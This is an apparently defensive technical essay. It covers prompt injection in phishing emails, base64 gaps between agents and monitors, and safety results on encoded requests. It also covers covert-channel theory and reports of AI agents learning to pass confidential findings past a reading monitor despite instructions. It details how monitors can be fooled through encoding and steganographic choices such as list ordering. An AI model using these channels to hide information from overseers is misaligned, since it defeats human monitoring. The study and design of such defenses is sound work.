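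*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human users and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud of this kind that Sublime Security reported on October 26, 2026. The visible part of the email presented a financial controller with an invoice for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company. It appeared to have the backing of the controller's chief executive or co-founder, and it offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The hidden part instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attachment, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address.

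Many companies want an email agent to forward invoices to accounts payable. A log entry for that step would look like the system working as intended, and a reviewer who opened the original email would find a plausible invoice. Neither would show that forwarding it was the attacker's idea. The attacker also had two chances to succeed, because the controller's agent might pass the email on even if the controller ignored it.

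Sublime tried the message on several models. Some included the hidden text in a summary, some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it, and some never mentioned it. The last outcome is hard to interpret because software may have removed the hidden text before the model received it, the model may have read the text and disregarded it, or the model may not have connected it with anything worth mentioning in a summary. Trent reports neither the number of messages nor any losses, so the case shows that attackers are trying this but not how often it succeeds.

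### When only one of them can decode

Reviewers of ordinary software encountered a related problem in 2024 with XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that many Linux systems include. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust added a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Much of the malicious code was public, stored in the project's binary files and presented as test data. Nobody could read these files at sight, and they raised no suspicion because a compression project needs test files, including deliberately damaged ones. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slow, not by reading the files.

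The sixth quiz question was invisible, whereas these files were visible but unreadable. An agent's monitor can face the same problem as the XZ reviewers. If a web page contains an encoded instruction, the agent and the monitor may both receive the same string, but if only the agent can decode it, the string is effectively meaningless to the monitor.

Agents have an advantage because they can use tools. The agent in the shop example decoded `SGkh` with a command, but a monitor that only reads text has to decode the string unaided, unless someone runs its input through a decoder first. The monitor also has to identify the string as worth decoding. A model that decodes base64 correctly when asked may still fail to decode a string in the middle of a long log, especially if the string is labeled as a random identifier.

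Base64Bench, a set of tests from 2025, measured how well models could encode and decode base64 without tools. The test strings ranged from short familiar phrases to long runs of random characters. The leading models of the time did fairly well up to random strings of medium length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best. The models became less reliable as the strings got longer and more random. A model could have memorized the encoding of a common phrase but is unlikely to have memorized that of a random string, so the models were probably working out at least part of the answer. A monitor with the same weakness might decode an English sentence correctly but garble a password.

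Scores differed widely between models, and those differences matter more for oversight than the best score does. Leading models have improved greatly since 2025, so the old results probably understate what a current agent can decode unaided. But organizations often have reasons to choose a cheaper model as the monitor, because it has to check every step. VirusTotal (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3 Flash, a model built for speed, to analyze the contents of submitted skills. That may be sensible for most of what a skill contains, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt warned in 2023 that a filter built on a model unable to read base64 could not flag harmful requests or answers written in it.

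A stronger agent can therefore make an unchanged monitor less effective. Suppose an organization tests its monitor on an agent that can't decode a certain format, and finds that instructions encoded in that format do no harm. If it then upgrades only the agent, those instructions may start to work, even though the monitor still does as well on the old tests.

### Safety training covers fewer forms of text than the model understands

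When an agent can read an instruction that its reviewer can't, preventing harm depends largely on whether the agent refuses harmful requests. Its training to refuse may be weaker for such text. A language model first learns from an enormous range of material, including program code, many languages and plenty of base64. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. As a result, the model can understand forms of text in which it has had little or no practice refusing.

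A model's ability to understand requests carries over to unusual forms of text, but its tendency to refuse harmful ones may not. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatched generalization, a term taken from Wei and colleagues (2023). Giarrusso and colleagues write that models may become more vulnerable as requests move further from the text used in safety training. They group the ways to get around a model's safeguards into seven families, one of which is encoding and disguise.

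*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which base64, ciphers, non-English scripts and visual arrangements of text changed how safely models responded. The title of one of these studies, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* by Yuan and colleagues, reflects the problem that a model must be able to read a disguised request before it can comply with it. Disguised content can also affect monitors. In a 2025 study that Maddula cites, adding emoji to harmful content made AI judges less accurate at detecting it, although a person could still read it easily.

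Most of the models in those early studies are now several generations old. Developers can include encoded requests in safety training once they know about them, so a weakness found in 2023 may no longer exist in a current model. The general argument is harder to dismiss, because it would apply again whenever a model learned to understand a form of text its safety training did not cover.

### When a good safety score reflects incomprehension

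Maddula's own study, from October 2026, tested five small models whose weights anyone can download. Maddula put each of 300 harmful requests into seven forms, plain text and six altered versions including base64, which made 2,100 prompts and 10,500 responses across the five models. Many safety tests only record whether a model gave harmful help. Maddula also separated safe responses from those in which the model hadn't understood the request, and used a fourth category for responses that were impossible to classify.

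The models gave harmful help in 343 of 1,500 responses (22.9%) when the requests were in plain text, and in 2 of 1,500 (0.13%) when they were in base64. But in 984 of the encoded cases (65.6%), the model failed to understand the request, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that encoding made the models much safer.

Maddula also looked at what happened to the 343 requests that had drawn harmful help in plain text. When the same models received these requests in base64, they failed to understand 299, responded safely to 34 and gave unclassifiable responses to 10. Some of the failed responses were fluent but unrelated to the request. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about attacking a database, and Gemma 3 4B gave plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party in response to one about manufacturing chemicals. Models frequently wrote that they had decoded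 the text before answering a different question.

The average conceals large differences between the five models:

| Model | Harmful help, plain text | Harmful help, base64 | Failed to understand, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 0% | 96.7% |

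The last three models scored well because they didn't understand the encoded requests. The most striking example is Mistral 7B, which helped with nearly every harmful request in plain text and none in base64. It failed to understand 290 of its 300 encoded requests, so at most ten responses could show how it treats encoded requests it understands. A version of Mistral with the same safety training but better decoding might be dangerous, and these test results would not reveal that.

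Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, usually understood the base64 requests, and most of their responses were safe. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful help in 2 of the 251 cases (0.8%) that remained after excluding the 49 it didn't understand, compared with 12% in plain text. Mismatched generalization would be expected to raise that rate, not lower it. The results for these two models therefore provide no evidence that base64 weakened their refusals, and Gemma 2 9B seems to have become more cautious.

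That caution may not have required much understanding, however. Maddula counts a short refusal as safe, and a model could refuse simply because a prompt containing a block of symbols and a command to follow it looks suspicious. Harmless requests in the same encoding would help to show whether the model understood the text. A model that could read them would answer correctly, one that refused encoded text on sight would refuse them too, and one that couldn't decode them would answer the wrong question. Maddula included no such requests, and acknowledges that the results can't separate a general difficulty in reading altered text from effects specific to harmful requests.

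The figure of 65.6% may also be too high. An AI judge assigned most of the labels, and a human annotator checked a sample. For the three forms that models found hardest to understand, the annotator confirmed 19 of 29 labels of incomprehension, and reclassified 6 as safe, 2 as harmful and 2 as unclassifiable. But the figure for Mistral 7B, 96.7%, is too high for labeling errors of that size to change the overall finding. Each model answered each prompt only once, and at least four of the five ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse at decoding. The results are also weak evidence about the much larger models that now run most agents.

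Invisible characters had almost no effect on the models' comprehension. The models failed to understand fewer than 1% of the prompts that contained them, and gave harmful help in 17.2% of responses. The characters accompanied plain text and carried no message, so the result shows only that the models could understand the text despite them.

A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, would have received a perfect score on a test that recorded only harmful answers, because all 300 of its responses to the encoded requests were empty. The cause was apparently a setting in part of the test run. When Maddula reran a sample of prompts from that part without the limit on output length, every response contained text. The main analysis leaves the model out.

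For an organization choosing a monitor, the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. Gemma 3 4B is newer than Gemma 2 9B but less than half its size, and it failed to understand 96.3% of the encoded requests, compared with 16.3% for Gemma 2 9B. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to whether it can read what an agent reads. The fluent failures are a particular concern because a monitor that misreads an attack as a recipe for tomato sauce would pass it as harmless, whereas one that reports an unreadable string at least gives a person a reason to investigate.

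## What does covert channel theory say can be closed?

An organization can give its monitor a decoder so that it can read base64. But a reviewer who reads every message correctly can still miss information that an agent passes on through its choice of order, timing or form. Computer security researchers have studied these covert channels since the early 1970s. They worked out how much information a channel can carry, when a reviewer can detect its use, and when a designer can close it without needing to detect its use.

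### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it doesn't pass any to the program's owner. The customer generally won't see a leak, though they can see wrong results if the program does its job badly.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can open. Less obviously, the program could encode information in the bill it issues, since the owner gets a copy, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that a second program can pick up the message from the changes in speed. Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes like the last one, which were not meant to carry information at all. Later writers use the term more broadly.

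Forbidding a program to call any other program, including the operating system, would stop every leak. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, and it would be even less practical for an agent, whose usefulness comes from its tools. A weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs, but any untrusted program it calls must also be confined. For an agent, that would cover every script it runs and every subagent it launches.

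Lampson's more useful idea was masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into a channel. If the vendor publishes its prices, the customer can work out the bill independently, so the program cannot encode anything in it. The shop owner from the earlier example could do the same with `total.py`. A whole-number total between 0 and 99,999 has 100,000 possible values, so it could carry up to 16.6 bits. If the owner's accounting software calculates the total separately and accepts only a matching answer, the script cannot use the total to pass on hidden information.

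Masking the load on a computer is harder. The operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its behavior follows a fixed pattern. Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer can close every channel on a list without knowing whether the list is complete.

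### A warden who reads every message

Ten years later, Gustavus Simmons illustrated the same difficulty with a story about two prisoners planning an escape. The warden will carry their messages only if allowed to read them. The prisoners accept and look for a way to communicate secretly in messages that the warden will read and approve.

According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story originated when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were meant to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, without revealing others, such as their location. The country that owned a sensor needed encryption to be sure the readings were genuine, and the host country needed to check that they contained nothing extra. One solution was to give the host a key that could decrypt the readings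 but not forge them.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained how this check could fail. Suppose every reading has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected reading, and correctly concludes that the text contains nothing else. But the sender chose which form to send, and a receiver who can tell them apart learns one bit from that choice. Simmons then applied the idea to two digital signature schemes and found that the hidden channel could carry as much as the open one. Another researcher broke one of the schemes within a week of the presentation, but that didn't affect the general argument.

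Decoding recovers a message but discards the sender's choice of how to encode it. A reviewer who sees only the decoded text has no evidence that there was a choice.

### Content that is hidden and content that is merely unread

Most of the unreadable material in an agent's log is visible, unlike the prisoners' messages. A reviewer can see `SGkh` and tell that it is probably encoded, but a message carried by the order of a list gives no sign that it exists. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish cryptography from steganography in the same way.

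| | Opaque content | Covert content |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A base64 string or an encrypted file | A message in the order of a list |
| What the reviewer sees | Something unreadable | Something ordinary |
| What the reviewer needs | The public rule or the key | A reason to suspect a message, then the rule |
| Do limits on how much a channel carries apply? | Yes, but the amount is usually large | Yes |
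| Do limits on detecting a message apply? | No, since its presence is obvious | Yes |

The theory of detection therefore gives no reason for pessimism about base64, since a monitor can decode the string. Even without the key, a monitor can detect an encrypted file and block it.

Some content belongs in both columns, such as the XZ Utils test files, which were in plain view but had a hidden purpose. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) makes the general point with a properly encrypted message, which looks exactly like random bits. Nobody could tell it was a message in a place where people normally send random bits, but a prison warden would confiscate it. An agent's log is more like the first setting, because unreadable content is normal there.

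### How much a free choice can carry

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass through it reliably. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the standard definition, in which X is what the sender puts into the channel and Y is what the receiver gets out.

```
H(X)    uncertainty about X before the receiver sees anything
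        = - sum of P(x) × log2 P(x) over all possible x
H(X|Y)  uncertainty about X that remains after the receiver sees Y
I(X;Y)  = H(X) - H(X|Y), the information that gets through, in bits
C       = the largest I(X;Y) the sender can achieve by varying
          how often it sends each x
```

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to list six products by price, and there are two products at each of three prices. Either product in a pair can come first, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings satisfy the request. If another program can see the list and knows what each ordering stands for, the agent's choice of ordering can carry at most log2(8) = 3 bits. A 256-bit encryption key could be sent in 86 such lists.

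Now suppose a program rewrites every list before anyone else sees it, putting products with the same price in alphabetical order. The receiver sees the same list whichever of the eight versions the agent chose, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the capacity is zero. The shopper loses nothing, because the order within each pair had no meaning.

Partial measures are less effective. If the program instead shuffles the tied products in a random half of the lists, and the receiver can't tell which half, each list still carries about 0.78 bits, so one hundred lists carry about 78 bits instead of 300. The noise forces the sender to repeat itself, which slows the message but doesn't stop it. Lampson likewise observed that a program can use a suitable code to send information through system load, however small its effect on the computer, as long as the effect isn't zero.

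### What a detector can miss

Capacity measures what a channel could carry, but not whether a reviewer would notice someone using it. Cachin, in work first presented in 1998, treated that as a statistical test. A reviewer sees some content and has to decide whether it is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Let P_C be the probabilities of different contents in ordinary work, and P_S the probabilities when there is a hidden message. The relative entropy measures how much the two differ:

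```
D(P_C || P_S) = sum over all contents q of
                P_C(q) × log2( P_C(q) / P_S(q) )
```

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it increases as they move apart. Suppose it is at most ε bits. Let α be the share of ordinary content that the reviewer wrongly flags, and β the share of message-carrying content that the reviewer misses. Every possible rule for flagging content then obeys the following inequality:

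```
α × log2( α / (1-β) )  +  (1-α) × log2( (1-α) / β )   ≤   ε

no false alarms (α = 0):   log2( 1/β ) ≤ ε,  so  β ≥ 2^(-ε)
for ε = 0.1:               β ≥ 2^(-0.1) = 0.933
```

The inequality holds because the reviewer decides whether to flag from the content alone, and processing the content cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart. With ε = 0.1 and no false alarms, the reviewer misses at least 93% of the content that carries a message.

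A reviewer can reach this limit exactly if, for example, 93.3% of message-carrying logs are just like ordinary ones and the other 6.7% contain a feature that never occurs in ordinary work. Flagging only that feature catches 6.7% of message-carrying logs with no false alarms. Often the result is worse. If every message-carrying log could also have come from ordinary work, a reviewer who must never raise a false alarm can't flag any of them. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the reviewer can catch at most about 10% under the same inequality.

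Repetition helps the reviewer much more. If an agent sends n independent pieces of content, each with a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, the total is 0.1n bits. The minimum share missed falls to 50% after 10 pieces and to about 0.1% after 100. The reviewer may miss more than these minimums, but Cachin also shows that with the best test, the share missed falls at close to the same rate over a long series. A reviewer who combines the evidence will therefore eventually detect an agent that keeps using a slightly unusual channel. To stay hidden, the agent would have to make each message less conspicuous as the number of messages grows, which usually means sending less information in each.

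The exception is a channel with ε = 0. Suppose ordinary agents choose evenly among the eight orderings of the product list, and so does an agent that uses the choice to send 3 bits. The probabilities are then identical, and no number of lists will reveal the difference. But if ordinary agents nearly always put tied products in alphabetical order, the same message would stand out within a few lists.

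Cachin's model assumes that the reviewer knows both sets of probabilities and lacks only the secret key that the sender and receiver share. It also assumes that the sender either hides messages throughout or never does, and that the reviewer sees only the content and doesn't alter it. In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities for an AI agent, because they change with every task and model, so nobody can calculate ε for a real log. Not knowing the probabilities makes the reviewer's job harder, but the minimum error rate still applies. A reviewer who also has other evidence, such as a record of what a script did, may be able to tell whether the sender is hiding messages even when the text doesn't show it.

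### Wardens who rewrite

The last assumption is that the reviewer doesn't alter anything. Anderson and Petitcolas call such a reviewer a passive warden. An active warden changes the messages to remove anything that might be hidden in them. Wartime postal censors, for example, deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters and moved the hands of watches in parcels. When one censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", the reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?"

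The censor did not need to know whether the telegram contained a code. The rewritten version meant the same thing to an honest reader and something different, or nothing, to anyone relying on the exact words. Cachin's bound doesn't limit an active warden, because the warden can remove a hidden message without detecting it. No statistical test can detect the message in the evenly distributed product lists, but putting tied products in alphabetical order removes it anyway. The rewriting program applies the same rule to every list and flags none, so it raises no false alarms.

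Anderson and Petitcolas say a warden can block a channel completely under two conditions. The warden must understand the possible variations at least as well as the people communicating, and must be able to separate those variations from the real content. Anderson and Petitcolas call a set of messages with the same meaning or effect an equivalence class. If the warden can recognize the whole class and always substitute the same member, the sender's choice within it is lost. This is easy for the product list because a program can recognize a tie.

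A covert channel is much harder to close when the variation that carries the message is part of the content. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a message encoded in the places a short story mentions and their order. To remove it, a warden would have to rework the plot. Between these extremes, the warden can reduce how much gets through by adding variations of their own, but can't stop it.

Paraphrasing an agent's messages with another model changes the wording but aims to keep the meaning, so it should disrupt a hidden message that depends on particular words but preserve one that depends on which facts appear. Ghanem's 2026 study of agents, discussed below, cites *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that covert coordination between language models can survive paraphrasing.

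Rewriting can also remove information the user needs. The tied products had no meaningful order, but a ranking by quality does, and sorting it alphabetically would destroy the answer. A designer has to decide in advance which differences matter to the user, because rewriting damages the work if it removes a difference that matters and leaves a channel open if it keeps one that doesn't.

### How slow is slow enough?

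If some channels must stay open, an organization needs to know how much leakage is acceptable. The US Defense Department gave early guidance in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, which include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classes more than 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that could leak information as fast as it displayed it could hardly be called secure. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

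The guideline accepted slow channels because eliminating them often made a system slower for everyone. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll database in which a low-security program asks a high-security one to calculate an employee's pay, waits for confirmation, and then resets the hours worked. The high-security program could leak information by varying how long it takes to confirm. A filter can prevent this by sending a blank reply at once, but that reply doesn't show whether the request arrived, so the low-security program may reset the hours before the high-security program has used them.

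Adding noise has a similar drawback. In another of their examples, 15 participants must all approve a database update, and one can signal to another by refusing. Random refusals by the others would disguise the signal. By their formulas, if each participant refuses 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an ordinary update then takes nearly 5 attempts on average. At 20%, the capacity falls to about 0.03 bits and an update takes about 28 attempts.

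Their main objection is to using capacity as a measure of danger. They construct a channel in which the first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so over a long period the average rate approaches zero, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers its first four bits perfectly in 15 ticks, which is enough to leak a four-bit secret. They propose a "small message criterion" based on how long a message the channel could deliver, in how much time and how accurately. An organization would set these limits according to how sensitive its secrets are.

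*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and those that fail only if it escapes fast enough. A stolen encryption key is a failure of the first kind, and a leaked video feed is closer to the second.

The objection is strong in the earlier example. An agent that produces 100 product lists in an hour can leak 300 bits in that time, or about 0.08 bits per second. That rate is below even the 1985 threshold for keeping a record, but the hour's total is enough for a 256-bit key. The Defense Department's numbers still give a sense of scale for bulk data, but protecting a short secret requires a limit on the total that can leak during the task.

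### Covert messages between AI agents

The prisoners in Simmons's story need an agreed code, but some AI agents have learned to communicate secretly without agreeing on one beforehand. *Despite Instructions* (2026) tested whether agents could develop a code through experience, without a codebook or changes to the underlying models. In its security experiment, agents wrote updates about an incident while a monitor read every message. They were told not to disclose a confidential finding, but several pairs learned to pass it on anyway. The receiving agent extracted more when it had previous experience with the sender.

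That last result matters for review because a monitor may read the same words without having learned what this sender's choices usually mean. The agents' shared history partly serves as the secret key in Cachin's model. The result applies to several pairs but not all, so it is evidence that agents can do this but not an estimate of how often they would.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to detect such coordination. The agents belong to different organizations, so the monitor can see their messages, tool calls and timing, but not the models' internal activations or private instructions. One proposed test case is an auction in which agents for competing suppliers secretly agree on who will win each round, though no single bid would look wrong.

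The main test measures mutual information, the same I(X;Y) as before, across many repeated runs. X is a feature of an agent's output, and Y is an outcome that colluding agents would care about, such as which company wins. Suppose a supplier uses each of two openings for its bid half the time, and each of two companies wins half the time. If the opening has no relation to the winner, the mutual information is 0 bits. If it always predicts the winner, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if it predicts the winner 75% of the time, about 0.19 bits. The monitor only needs to find that something in the agents' behavior predicts the result, and doesn't need to know what code they are using.

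Honest bids also affect who wins, so some dependence is normal. Ghanem's design therefore runs the detector on agents known not to be colluding and sets the threshold to flag at most 1%, or 0.1%, of those runs. It also combines the test with others that look at wording, timing and patterns of tool use, and compares the results with those it gets after shuffling the agents' identities. This works less well the more the honest runs differ from the real ones. If an organization sets the threshold on one type of auction and uses the detector on another, the false-positive rate could be quite different.

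The paper has no measured detection rates. Ghanem labels the numbers in its results tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced when the experiments have been run. Its firm numbers come from theory:

```
share caught  ≤  α + √(ε/2)         (ε in nats; 1 bit = 0.693 nats)

for ε = 0.005 nats:   √(0.0025) = 0.05
```

If a channel has a relative entropy of 0.005 nats per decision, any detector that sees only the agents' behavior therefore has a detection rate at most 5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. With a 1% false-positive rate, it could catch at most 6%. This ceiling is simpler than Cachin's inequality but less exact. For ε = 0.1 bits and no false alarms, it limits the detection rate to 19%, while Cachin's bound limits it to 6.7%.

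The ceiling drops further when the monitor sees less of the traffic. Under Ghanem's assumptions, a monitor that sees a quarter of the colluding agents' messages has half the margin, or 2.5 points instead of 5. Spreading a message over several sessions has a similar effect if the monitor analyzes each session separately. Linking an agent's sessions would let the evidence build up again, as it does in Cachin's repeated messages. Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, but many agents now keep such a memory.

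Ghanem also expects the design of an agent's tools to matter. If a tool accepts only arguments in a fixed format, the agent has fewer ways to vary a call that does the same job. A field that takes a whole number from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, while a free-text field of 20 characters can carry 120 bits even if it allows only the 64 characters of base64. The restriction applies to every call, including those that no detector would flag. Ghanem hasn't measured how much it helps in practice, but the definition of capacity implies that it should help.

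The hardest case for the detector is a signal carried by a choice among true statements. An agent reviewing a proposal might begin with a strength or a weakness, and both might be accurate and common in honest reviews, leaving no strange wording or false claim to detect. Only the relation between the choice and later outcomes could reveal the signal, and finding that relation requires many comparable runs. Removing the signal by rewriting is also difficult, because a program that rearranges the review may change which point the reader takes to be most important.

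### What stays open while an agent has choices

These results show that a designer can close some channels but only narrow others. Which is possible depends mostly on whether the user needs the agent to make the choice.

| What the agent can vary | Possible control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tied items | Sort them by a fixed rule | Nothing in the order |
| A figure with one right answer | Recompute it independently | Nothing in the figure |
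| Arguments in a tool call | Allow a fixed set of values | Up to log2 of the number of values, per call |
| Time of a reply | Release replies on a fixed schedule | Whether a reply is ready in time |
| Wording | Paraphrase | Choices that survive in the meaning |
| Which true facts to report | Require a complete list | Nothing in the selection, if the list really is complete |

Each control covers only the choice in its own row, and as Lampson warned, nobody can be sure that the rows cover every choice. The controls also have to apply before the information reaches anyone who could use it. Sorting the lists in a stored log doesn't close the channel if another agent has already received the originals.

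The last row is the most burdensome. Suppose a user asks an agent to research a company and report the four most useful findings, and it finds twelve that are about equally useful. There are 495 ways to choose four of the twelve, so the selection can carry almost 9 bits even after a program has sorted and paraphrased the report. The user can remove that choice by requiring the agent to report all twelve, but then has to read them all.

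## Does decoding content before review solve the problem?

A program can decode base64 before anyone reviews the step, but that may not be enough. Network security engineers dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s and found that a monitor had to both decode traffic well and interpret it the same way as the machine it was protecting.

### Traffic normalization

Computers send data over the internet in small numbered packets, and the receiving machine uses the numbers to put them in order. An intrusion detection system watches the packets for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) that this passive monitoring was fundamentally flawed. They tested four commercial systems, and none could correctly reassemble packets that arrived in fragments.

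Developers can fix a monitor that lacks the code to interpret some traffic. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) were more concerned with ambiguities that no improvement to the monitor would resolve. Different machines can interpret the same packets differently, and some packets may expire before they reach their destination. In one of their examples, a sender transmits two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: n or r, then o or i, then c or o, then t or e. Some machines keep the version that arrives first and others keep the later one. The receiving machine could end up with any of 16 combinations, including "root", "nice" and "rice", and the monitor can't tell which.

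Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites ambiguous packets before they reach either the monitor or the receiving machine. In this example, it would replace the later letters with the earlier ones, so the monitor and the receiving machine would both get "noct". The sender may not have intended that word, but only one reading is left. They identified more than 70 such rewrites for the main internet protocols, and their test program handled 100,000 packets per second.

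Some of the rewrites interfere with legitimate traffic. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many machines can forward it. If the normalizer raises a low counter, the packet will reach its destination, which removes the monitor's uncertainty about whether it will arrive. But this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by letting packets expire along the way.

Decoding content before review often gives the reviewer a decoded copy but leaves the AI agent's version unchanged, so the agent may still interpret the content differently. An organization can close that gap by giving the agent the decoded text too or, for a command, by making the harness run exactly the version that the reviewer approved. Neither is always possible. For example, an agent that checks a file's digital signature needs the original bytes.

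### A normalizer for agent trajectories

The following procedure combines steps from several recent systems.

```
normalize(content, depth):
  1. Save the original and record where it came from.
  2. Standardize the characters in a copy.
  3. Look for encoded strings, images and archives.
  4. Try the known decoders on each one.
       Readable result: record it, then repeat from step 2
                        at depth + 1.
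       No result:       mark it "not decoded" and give the reason.
  5. Stop at the limit on depth, size or time, and mark what is left.
  6. Show the original and decoded versions side by side.
```

Step 3 is harder than it looks because many ordinary words are also valid base64. For example, "home" decodes to three unprintable bytes, and "bill" decodes to `n)e`. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which looks for personal data in web traffic, tries base64 only on strings that match a strict pattern and accepts the result only if it is mostly printable text. The printable-text test would reject "home" but not "bill", so a minimum length is useful too. A random string of 24 base64 characters decodes entirely to printable English characters only about once in 56 million cases. However, a minimum of 24 would also skip short messages such as `SGkh`, so a designer has to choose between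 missing short messages and decoding ordinary words.

A program should do the decoding in step 4, since a model may guess. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models analyze malicious scripts, gives some models decoding tools and instructs them not to guess. These models may mark a finding as "suspected" only after a tool has failed or returned something other than text. Guesses can be hard to spot because they may be nearly right. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) warns that a model's attempted decoding can match 90% of the original's characters while omitting the harmful request, if the rest is standard wording. Its scoring therefore also checks for the important words.

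Shell commands need different treatment because the shell rewrites them before running them. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a normalizer with nine rewriting rules, including rules that fill in variables, decode escaped characters and join strings written in pieces. The normalizer never runs any part of a command, since running a dangerous command to inspect it would be unsafe. It therefore can't work out any part that depends on another command's output.

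Content may have several layers, so the procedure repeats. Suppose someone had encoded the shop's "Hi!" note twice:

```
original            U0draA==     orders.csv, row 5, "note"
layer 1   base64    SGkh
layer 2   base64    Hi!
layer 3   stopped: nothing left to decode
```

The monitor needs the last line of text, but a human reviewer may also want to know that there were two layers of encoding. One layer of base64 is routine in an email attachment, but two would be odd in a customer's note.

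Images and archives can bring in text that nobody asked for. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) points out that an agent asked to summarize a document may, in the course of ordinary work, extract text from its pictures or read the hidden description stored with them. The paper's proposed defense labels any text that comes out of a registered decoder, whatever the reason for running it. The label helps keep text found inside an image separate from the user's instructions.

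In step 6, the reviewer needs to trace each finding to its source. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* keeps the original and decoded versions of each message and maps anything found in the decoded version back to its place in the original, so a reviewer who doubts the decoding can check it.

### Rules for characters

Text that isn't encoded can still be ambiguous. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same, but a simple search for one will miss the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFC and NFD merge only characters that are equivalent in appearance and behavior. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that differ in appearance, so "¼" becomes "1/4" and a superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5.

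Unicode's broader normalization forms, such as NFKC, help a monitor find forbidden words written in unusual lettering, but they can also change the meaning of text. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, which would be a serious error in an invoice or a medical record. The Unicode standard says that these forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A normalizer can use NFKC to make a copy for the monitor to search, and keep the original text for people and the agent. It should join any pieces of text before normalizing them, because combining two normalized strings may produce one that is not normalized.

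The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) restricts invisible characters in identifiers, such as usernames, but some languages require them in ordinary writing. For example, adding an invisible character to the middle of the Persian word for "names" changes its meaning to "a letter." Deleting every invisible character would therefore damage legitimate text, so the reviewer's copy should show them as visible labels.

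Lookalike letters are another problem. The name "paypal" looks much the same when one of its letters is Cyrillic, but a computer treats it as a different name. The same standard defines a method that converts each string to a "skeleton", in which lookalikes share one form, and compares the skeletons. Skeletons are suitable only for comparison because the conversion changes the text, for example by turning the digit 1 into a lowercase L. The standard also warns that simple checks for lookalikes will flag many legitimate words, because many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other.

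These differences matter most in program code, where one character can change what the program does. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), a short program appears to set every cell of a table to zero but clears only the diagonal, because one letter "i" is Cyrillic. The standard recommends treating equivalent spellings of a variable's name as the same name, but says that programming languages shouldn't silently alter quoted text, which may need to stay exactly as written.

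### Decoding before classifying

The clearest evidence that decoding helps comes from *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter for messages to a chatbot. The filter looks for base64, decodes it and adds a marker. A small model then converts the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the message is harmful. The filter blocks the message if that probability is at least 0.25.

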